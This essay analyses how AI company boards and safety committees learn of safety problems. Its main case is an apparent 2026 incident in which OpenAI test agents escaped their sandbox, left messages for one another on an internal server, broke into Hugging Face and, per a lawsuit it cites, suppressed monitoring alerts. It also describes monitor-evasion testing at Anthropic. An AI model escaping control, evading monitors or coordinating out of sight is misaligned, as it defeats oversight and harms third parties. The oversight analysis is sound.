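If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but it must still share it with everyone else on the list. For example, if an engineer reports that the chief executive hid a test, the law still requires the company to tell the outside directors. This is a considerable improvement on OpenAI's situation before the 2023 dismissal, when the part-time directors heard about their colleagues' concerns months after they arose.

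SB 53's exception removes the company's duty to show the report to the person it accuses, but does not expressly forbid anyone from doing so. The other officers who receive the report may work for that person. SB 53 also does not specify who should run the reporting channel, so a company could give the job to an executive who reports to the chief executive. A board could close these gaps by having the reports go first to an independent director.

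When directors receive no employee reports in a quarter, they cannot easily tell whether no employee reported anything or someone failed to pass a report on. This is Dye's problem again, since directors have no reason to expect that there was anything to send. If a system that management could not alter gave each report a serial number as it came in, directors could notice a missing one.

Quarterly reporting is also slow for a company that launches models often. An employee's concern would wait about six weeks on average, and up to three months, before it reached the directors. At OpenAI's recent pace of launches, there is a fair chance the next model would be on sale by then. The channel can therefore reveal that an executive omitted something, but it may do so too late for the directors to act before the launch.

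It leaves out much of what a board would want to know about executives' honesty. Mira Murati's claim that Altman misrepresented the legal department's view of a safety review might not have qualified, because an untrue remark to a colleague isn't necessarily a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules. Her job might not have been covered either. An engineer who mistook a model's escape for a software fault would have no reason to file a report.

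Under SB 53, information also goes only to the developer's directors and officers. Anthropic's directors must receive the reports, but the trustees who elect most of them have no right to a copy under the law. On the natural reading, OpenAI's reports go to the directors of its business, OpenAI PBC. Kolter should then get them under the memorandum, as additional safety information shared with that board, but Christiano would have no such right.

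SB 53 gives the state faster notice than it gives directors. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and mostly covers cases in which someone is hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

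The law does not require the company to send directors a copy of these reports. A safety board could demand to receive each one when the state does, at almost no cost. An executive who wanted to hide the incident from the board would then have to hide it from the state too. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

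## OpenAI's safety committee and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

In July 2026, when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had held its new rights for about nine months, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, took part in the attack. They were taking a cybersecurity test in what OpenAI believed was a sealed environment. Some OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble since late May. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before OpenAI told the public on July 21.

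### Who knew what, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so they are the company's account of its own conduct.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a note for other agents on an internal server, starting an improvised message board | Apparently nobody |
| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which saw some of this and some of the messages |
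| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders, who traced it to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashed the server | Responders, who found signs of an administrator-level compromise |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | Unclear who approved this |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
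| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | The public, though not that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in the next day | Security staff, then executives |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part | The public |

The responders who handled the June alert found that agents were using the server as a message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Their teams closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Specialists inside the company had failed to pass the information to one another well before anyone had to decide whether to tell the Carnegie Mellon professor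 on the safety committee.

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. This is good evidence that the people who asked did not yet suspect OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI admits that it handled the early signs badly. It wrote in its technical report that some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have." The summary also lists weak escalation among the causes. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, also reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

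Outsiders have checked only part of this. OpenAI asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not May, June or the decision to restart the tests, which matter most for judging what executives and the committee could have known.

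### The warnings that executives set aside

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. *The New York Times*, which saw the messages, reported the exchange on September 29 in an article also published in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

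According to Yang Liang's (2026) summary of the article for the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri added that the company had slowed some AI development and needed to improve faster.

The emails are documented, but the claim that nothing changed rests on the word of two people. Still, the employees seem to have been right on the main point. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors for reading models' written reasoning did not run on the tests behind the break-in. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

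A warning that came true looks more obvious afterward. Executives at a company like OpenAI probably receive many warnings. Suppose they get 40 a year and two of those precede a serious incident. Setting aside any particular warning will turn out fine 95 percent of the time, but newspapers will later report the other two. Acting on a warning is still worthwhile if it would prevent the incident and the incident would cost more than 20 times as much as the precaution (1 ÷ 0.05). A break-in at another company seems likely to cost more than 20 times as much as extending monitors that OpenAI already had.

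When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general negotiated a requirement that directors of OpenAI PBC consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The executives apparently settled the question of monitoring themselves. If it had reached the board, a release date would have been a poor reason for going without monitoring, unless the directors thought the date served the mission.

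None of this shows that executives knew agents were escaping. The two employees complained about missing monitors, perhaps before the first message appeared on the server. An executive who declines to install a monitor will not know what it would have caught. That is poor judgment rather than concealment, unless the executive wanted to avoid finding out. But it leaves a safety committee as badly informed as concealment would, and with no record to inspect.

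Altman, the chief executive, may have known less than other executives. OpenAI employees told the *Times* that he was not deeply involved in security and that many day-to-day security decisions fell to Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer. Altman is the only member of management on either of OpenAI's boards, so directors who relied on him for information about security would have depended on what Brockman and Stuckey had told him.

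Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns internally even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Not For Private Gain, the group that tracks OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Soft information of this kind was evidently common inside the company, but that doesn't mean any director heard it.

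### When the committee heard

The earliest public sign that the SSC knew anything seems to be OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, in which the company wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the strict controls it was introducing and on their effects (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI had identified its agents' role only the day before, so it can hardly have given many briefings about the break-in by then. If the regular briefings also covered the repairs of early July, the committee may have heard about the server's compromise before the attack, but OpenAI has not said so.

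Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on July 24 an OpenAI spokesperson said the SSC was overseeing the company's review. On July 28 OpenAI promised to go through the finished review with the SSC and with the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders. OpenAI does not appear to have published when anyone first told the SSC about the message board, the June alert or the July outage.

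OpenAI PBC must also report publicly each year on progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, before the report had appeared, and asked OpenAI to use it to explain how the SSC learned of incidents and what the committee did about them.

The committee's formal rights may not have brought it the news in time. It has most leverage when management wants to release a model, but the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch request would have come before the committee. The committee also has a right to approve actions relating to safety and security. Restarting a dangerous test after a security breach sounds like one, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets that phrase. Zico Kolter, the committee's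 chair, is entitled to the safety information that OpenAI PBC's board receives, but this would have helped only if someone had told that board.

A scheduled list of incidents might have worked better, depending on how often it came. Suppose management had to send the committee a complete list at fixed intervals, with the dates falling at random relative to these events. The table gives the chance that a list would have arrived between each sign and July 7, when the tests resumed.

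| Sign | Days until tests resumed | Monthly list | Quarterly list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized internet access, about May 26 | 42 | Certain | 46% |
| Alert of June 27 | 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Server compromise found July 5 | 2 | 7% | 2% |

The committee would have learned of the May episode from a monthly list if the team that noticed it had reported it to whoever compiled the list. Only an immediate notice would have helped with the July 5 compromise, the most alarming of the three. OpenAI's plan after the incident sets out when staff must escalate a problem, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. OpenAI's technical report describes the SSC as providing independent oversight but does not mention a duty to notify it when staff must escalate a problem.

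### What California's lawsuit might bring out

The answer may come out in court, as did much of what the public knows about 2023. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI PBC on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

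No court has tested these allegations. One is that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Someone must notice a sign to ignore it, so the phrase leaves open whether executives knew.

According to the complaint, OpenAI also said it realized it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account is slightly more favorable to the company. In that account, OpenAI's own tool raised the alert on July 19, and the next day its staff found stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which helped confirm the connection.

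California's most useful allegation for judging oversight is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). A similar comparison would have helped Wells Fargo's directors. The figures don't show how many of the incidents the SSC's members had heard about by July 7. It could have been all or none, so this is an obvious question to ask them.

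Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have disclosed escapes by their own models, so his reply is a fair answer to the charge of unusual recklessness, but it doesn't explain the gap between 80 and 27.

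Because the Foundation is a defendant, the case could force the disclosure of the committee's papers as well as management's. It also gives the directors a personal reason to be careful about what they say they knew, since they will have to explain why they did not act if they heard early, or why they had no better source if they heard late.

### Hidden, unknown or judged unimportant

If the committee heard of no warning signs before the attack, executives may have hidden them, not known about them, or thought them too minor to report. The committee may also have heard of the signs and let the tests continue, in which case the fault lay with the overseers and not with the information they received. Different records would support each explanation.

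| Explanation | Records that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Executives hid the signs | A draft briefing with an incident deleted, or an assurance to the committee from someone who had read the alert | Apparently nothing |
| Executives did not know | Alerts and messages that stop below executive level | OpenAI's account of the July 5 response and its inquiry of July 17 |
| Executives knew and thought the signs minor | Messages in which they discuss an incident and dismiss it, and similar treatment of other incidents | Their reply to the two employees, which was about monitoring |
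| The committee knew | Committee papers or minutes from before July 7 | Apparently nothing |

On present evidence, ignorance seems the most likely explanation for the message board and the escapes. The reply to the two employees looks more like a judgment that monitoring could wait. Both interpretations depend heavily on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. No public evidence shows that an executive concealed anything from the SSC, but no one has ruled it out.

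It is hardest to tell whether an executive hid an incident or thought it minor, because in both cases the executive knew about it and said nothing. The pattern across many incidents would help. Suppose the committee heard about 27 of 80 incidents. If executives had picked those 27 without regard to seriousness, the chance that none of the ten worst would be among them is about 1 percent. If all ten were missing, it would therefore be difficult to believe that executives had merely overlooked incidents or left out trivial ones. The executives' judgment would look reasonable if the committee had heard about the worst incidents and the omissions were mostly small. Someone independent of management would have to rank the incidents, since an executive who wanted to hide one could also rate it as minor.

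The remedy depends on the answer, as it did with the failed test in the earlier example. If executives thought the signs were minor, the committee should write its own definition of what counts as serious.

Even a right to inspect the records has a new weakness, because AI models may be able to tamper with them. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The logs might therefore omit problems even though no engineer or executive had hidden them.

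### Four members and perhaps no staff

At least some of the SSC's members probably knew enough to understand a warning. Of the four members in November 2025, Kolter studies machine learning, Paul Nakasone once headed the National Security Agency, Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive, and Adam D'Angelo had sat on a board in 2023 that learned things late. Kolter and Nakasone could probably have understood why the June alert mattered from a one-paragraph summary.

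The committee's members did lack time and, as far as the public can tell, help. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit had hired people for its grants and general operations but apparently nobody to oversee the business, and it had no chief executive. At six hours a month each, four members have 288 hours a year. If all 80 incidents arrived within a year and each member spent 45 minutes on each one, the incidents would take 240 of those hours. Each member would have 12 hours left that year for models awaiting release and for the incident reports. OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages, and METR and Redwood's to 91.

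A small staff could sort the incidents and bring the worst ten to the committee's members. OpenAI PBC must provide people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, so the committee may lack such a staff because nobody has asked for one. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety." He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may not have been thinking about oversight. But a chair who sees the business as responsible for safety might not think to hire anyone to check the business's work.

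The overlap between the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI PBC makes the committee's position more awkward. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business. The overlap should help keep the committee informed, since three of its members would hear anything that OpenAI PBC's board heard. But nearly everyone entitled to challenge the business also shared responsibility for running it. Two of the directors on both boards are the chief executives of Nubank and BNY, customers important enough for OpenAI to profile on its website. Not For Private Gain says this may create conflicts of interest. A customer has reasons to want models soon as well as reasons to want them secure.

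Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board on September 9, seven weeks after the disclosure, somewhat improved oversight. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the organization that METR grew out of, so he probably knows many of the people who would notice a problem first. He can judge what they tell him without waiting for management to explain it, and like Kolter he has no seat on the board of the business. But he is also a part-time director, and his contacts are useful only while OpenAI's researchers feel free to talk.

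### Three dismissals in October

On October 1, three weeks after Christiano's appointment, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni worked on testing models for alignment. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead a program that sets out the case that a model is safe.

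OpenAI said the fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken "the trust essential to our work." It later told Fortune, without giving specifics, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its information policies. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

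The three published a letter on October 8, addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny having gone outside their jobs. Their explanations differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he says the company was still working out its policies for the investigation as it went along.
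- Balesni had been seeking agreement between companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

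They also deny leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. They mention a rumor that someone had shared a board-level memo, and say that nobody at OpenAI raised this with them.

The public can't tell who is right. The researchers have given more detail than OpenAI, but they have reputations to protect, and an employer often has legal reasons to say little about people it has fired. Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have believed he was following the norms while OpenAI believed he had broken a written rule.

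The SSC is better placed to find out. It could ask for the policies that applied in September, the messages that OpenAI objected to, and examples of how the company had treated similar conduct by people who were not investigating a safety failure. If OpenAI had overlooked the same conduct elsewhere, it would need to explain the firings. The committee's published powers do not include reversing a dismissal, but asking these questions is part of its job if the firings affect whether it hears about danger.

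### What the firings do to the board's informal sources

The researchers write that if OpenAI now fires people for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Wang warned in a post that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

Balesni's case is the most relevant to part-time overseers because he says he had been in touch with board members. A director who talks to a researcher about one subject may hear about another, and OpenAI's directors have now lost at least one such contact. Employees who knew about those conversations may conclude that a director's interest does not protect them, and they may keep quiet even if they are wrong about why OpenAI fired him.

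OpenAI also has a reasonable argument. Directors need candid written advice, and executives will put less in writing if they expect it to reach a journalist or a competitor. Outside investigators also get better access if the company trusts employees to control what they pass on. If the three did break clear rules, dismissing them might protect the flow of documents to the board more than it discourages conversation. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of raising a safety concern with a director.

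The episode also gave the committee some information it might not otherwise have received. Former employees, who no longer had jobs at OpenAI to lose, wrote to it by name, told it that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. Employees had also spoken up before the firings, when 394 of them signed a petition for pacing AI development. But directors can learn from a petition only what employees think about the industry, and from former employees only what they knew when they left. Neither source replaces a current researcher who can mention it when a new test goes wrong.

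The firings have probably made directors' informal sources worse, at least for a while, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees have to judge the risk of speaking up from what they can see, and they saw a security guard walk METR's main contact out of the building. OpenAI could limit the damage by stating in writing that speaking to a member of the SSC about safety is never a breach of confidentiality. If it dismissed people for the reasons it gave, it would have little to lose from such a statement.

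Directors could also measure the effect by counting the anonymous safety reports that reach them each quarter under California's SB 53. If OpenAI's channel usually received six reports a quarter, and employees remained as willing to report and had as much to report, it would receive two or fewer in the quarter after the firings only about 6 percent of the time by chance. In the months after the worst incident in the company's history, directors should if anything expect more reports than usual. A fall could mean that OpenAI had fixed its problems, but so soon after July 2026 the committee would be unwise to assume that.

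## Staff and outside assessors who can inform a board

An OpenAI researcher who tells a director about a bad test result risks a job that executives control. Someone who works for the overseers, or for an outside organization, has less to fear. OpenAI's safety committee apparently has no staff of its own, but in November 2026 the company agreed to let in evaluators from four outside organizations. How much these people can tell part-time overseers depends on how independent they are of the executives they might report on.

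Four questions test that independence:

- Who hires and dismisses them? An auditor will hesitate to expose a chief executive who can end the auditor's career.
- Who pays them? A firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to please whoever signs it.
- Who sets their questions? An assessor whom management asks to check eleven tests will probably never see the twelfth.
- Who sees their report first? Executives who get it a month before the board have time to prepare an explanation or argue for softer wording.

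### When auditors stop depending on the people they audit

The best evidence that it matters how assessors are hired and paid comes from pollution audits in India. Factories in Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent someone to repeat some of the measurements.

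One experiment changed how factories' pollution auditors were hired, paid and checked. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, when 59 percent did. The changes made auditors 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made all three changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Many AI safety tests also lack a right answer of the kind a smokestack reading has.

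The evidence on internal auditors is weaker because nobody assigned them to companies at random. *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) studied 218 companies and found fewer signs of manipulated profits where internal audit was better. Its measure of quality included whether the auditors reported to the board's audit committee. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2015) found less misconduct by managers at companies with better internal audit, after allowing for the quality of the board and the outside auditor. This held for auditors' competence and for an overall quality score, so the value of independence alone is less certain.

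Reporting to directors can even make internal auditors more timid. In an experiment, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to judge the risk of fraud at a company. Those who were to report to the audit committee rated the risk lower than those who were to report to management, because they felt more personally threatened by taking bad news to the directors. One likely reason is that executives usually control an internal auditor's career, whoever receives the report.

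Such fears have some basis. In a 2015 survey of about 500 heads of internal audit in North America, Miller and Rittenberg found that 55 percent had at some time been ordered to drop or substantially change a valid finding. About half had been told by a superior to stay out of a high-risk area. These figures count anyone this had ever happened to, so they don't show how often it happens.

Internal auditors at the telephone company WorldCom alerted the board to improper accounting that an executive was concealing. In June 2002, Cynthia Cooper's audit team was examining billions of dollars of ordinary costs that the company had recorded as investments. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked Cooper to postpone the work. She went to the chair of the audit committee instead, and within two weeks the board had dismissed Sullivan, who later pleaded guilty to fraud.

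Cooper's department reported to Sullivan for most purposes and had worked mainly on operations rather than the accounts, which probably helps explain why the fraud lasted more than a year. She could reach the directors, but before she did, someone else had largely decided what her team examined.

American mutual funds have a stronger arrangement. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule adopted in 2003 requires each fund to have a chief compliance officer. The fund's directors approve the officer's appointment and pay, and nobody can remove the officer without their consent. The officer also meets the independent directors at least once a year without managers present. The rule shows that part-time directors can have an employee whom management can't fire, though it doesn't prove that the arrangement works. A safety committee could hire two or three people on similar terms.

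### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid. The lid was more than six inches thick, but at the bottom of the hole, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the reactor's pressure.

The plant's operator, a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy, had a standing Company Nuclear Review Board that advised its executives. The board's members were nuclear specialists, far better qualified for their task than most company directors are for theirs.

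Official reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Government Accountability Office concentrate on the plant's staff and government inspectors, so we have to infer what the review board could have learned, mostly from the plant's own records. In April 2000, staff photographed rust-colored deposits running down from the lid and ran out of time to remove them all. Yet an internal quality audit that summer praised the engineers for making sure the lid was thoroughly clean. Boards of this kind relied heavily on such audits and on managers' presentations, and this audit would have given an expert who read it a reason to stop worrying about the lid.

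By late 2001, staff were also changing the filters on an air monitor as often as every other day because rust and dried acid kept clogging them. The engineers had an innocent explanation, since they knew of small leaks elsewhere. FirstEnergy's own investigation later blamed managers for putting production first and doing the minimum that regulators required.

Some employees also concealed information from the regulator, the NRC, though the findings don't establish that anyone deliberately deceived the review board. In the fall of 2001, the company wanted to keep the plant running past a deadline for inspecting the nozzles. It admitted in 2006 that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and it paid $28 million. Juries later convicted two former employees.

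Expertise helps only with signs that reach the expert. Suppose a sign of trouble has a 10 percent chance of reaching a board, and ordinary directors recognize half of the signs they see. They would catch 5 percent of all signs (0.1 × 0.5). Replacing them with experts who recognize 95 percent would raise this only to 9.5 percent, while getting half of all signs to the ordinary directors would raise it to 25 percent.

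Government inspectors worked full time at Davis-Besse, and they also missed the corrosion. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the NRC had considered the operator a good performer and had therefore made fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Outside assessors who work inside a company can still share management's confidence.

### Outsiders with a desk inside the company

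Nuclear inspectors are one model for embedded assessments of AI developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, argues that the assessors need access like an employee's. It cites the NRC's practice of stationing at least two inspectors at each plant but doesn't discuss Davis-Besse.

Outside evaluators used to test mainly models that were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is sound, though Apollo had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to do embedded evaluations itself. The argument applies equally to any check that OpenAI's SSC makes only before a release.

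The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that watch Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitors much less likely to check it. METR also found that a bug had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug within a day.

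Assessors like these can find problems that the executives don't know about. A board can't learn of such problems through better access to management's reports, which contain only what somebody at the company has already noticed.

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions: what the assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and to whom they can take a serious concern. They recommend that assessors examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. They also recommend that assessors be there continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from the report but not findings it disliked.

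The paper's recommendation on escalation is weaker against a dishonest executive. Assessors would take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, and only serious or unresolved concerns would go on to the board or a body such as the SSC or Anthropic's LTBT. That works well if the senior employee didn't know about the problem, but it gives a warning to one who was hiding it. Charnock and colleagues don't specify how serious a concern must be before it goes to the board. Sending the overseers every finding at the same time as management would be safer, with a one-page summary to help them cope with the volume.

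The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is firmer on this point. More than 100 people signed this open letter in September, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some of the others work for organizations that carry out assessments. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Assessors are independent of the company, keep control of what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings.
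2. Companies bring in several organizations with different views and expertise.
3. Assessors can publish their methods and findings, and have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards and other oversight bodies.
4. The company can't retaliate against them, and their funding continues even if their findings are unflattering.
5. They have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

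### What OpenAI agreed to in November

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access." Later that month OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing time for repairs is reasonable before telling the public about a security hole, but it doesn't justify delaying a report to the SSC.

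OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations on November 16:

- Apollo Research would have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, from training to internal use).
- METR would look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It could set its own priorities within that run.
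- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would help to monitor and debug training.

Apollo's six people alone could work about 4,080 hours (6 × 17 weeks × 40 hours), about 14 times the 288 hours that the SSC's four members might give in a year.

At least one of these assessors, Transluce, can reach the SSC. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, disagreements about access or redactions go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. If that isn't enough, Transluce can take its concerns to the SSC directly. OpenAI's announcement has a section on oversight and dispute resolution among its general protocols, so the other three organizations probably have a similar route.

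The SSC will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the Hugging Face agents ran mostly on such a model, so the part-time overseers will learn more about this than the public will. Transluce's terms don't specify whether the SSC will receive the findings before, after or at the same time as the executives.

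OpenAI has more control over what the assessors see. It approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The limits on whom Apollo's assessors can talk to are the most serious weakness for a board. They can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to report that an executive had hidden a test would therefore have to let the company know about the conversation first, and few are likely to try after the October firings.

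Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it may disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The confirmation rule sensibly guards against publishing gossip, but a report to the SSC shouldn't need it, since a director can treat an unconfirmed remark as a reason to look further.

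Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

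The first public dispute came within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said discussions were continuing. Nightingale thought Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was there to assess. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already warned that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

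Apollo and OpenAI may be describing the same offer, with Apollo judging it by the announcement and OpenAI by what it planned to add later. This disagreement is a good early test for the SSC, which could ask both for the written scope and decide what access the four questions require. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has asked the committee to do so.

In all four assessments, the assessors are looking for deception by models, and none of them checks whether executives are telling the SSC the truth. The committee could fill this gap cheaply by giving an assessor the papers it received over the past year and asking what is missing that a well-informed reader would expect to find. METR and Apollo would be well placed to notice a missing test.

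### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team "ongoing access" before Altman made his own promise. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei offered the team desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the team's reports, but not findings merely because they were unfavorable.

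On paper this is better than OpenAI's pilot, mainly because the team would not have to leave after a few weeks or months. It is less clear how the team would reach the overseers. Charnock and colleagues found no formal route for escalation in METR's public account of the March pilot, and they propose the LTBT as a place to take serious concerns. The trustees could probably secure the right to hear those concerns by asking for it while the terms are still new. They need it more than Anthropic's directors, who can already inspect the company's records.

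### What the White House accord requires

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers promise to monitor risks, establish internal controls, and have outside auditors or evaluators check that those controls work. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so companies may have to choose an auditor before they know exactly what it will check.

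The accord also calls for an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the company's response, while internal teams deal with the risks that come to light, as Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO*. At OpenAI that committee could be the SSC, and at Anthropic the board's safety and risk committee. A committee could meet this description without hiring the auditor or reading the report first, and could receive only management's summary.

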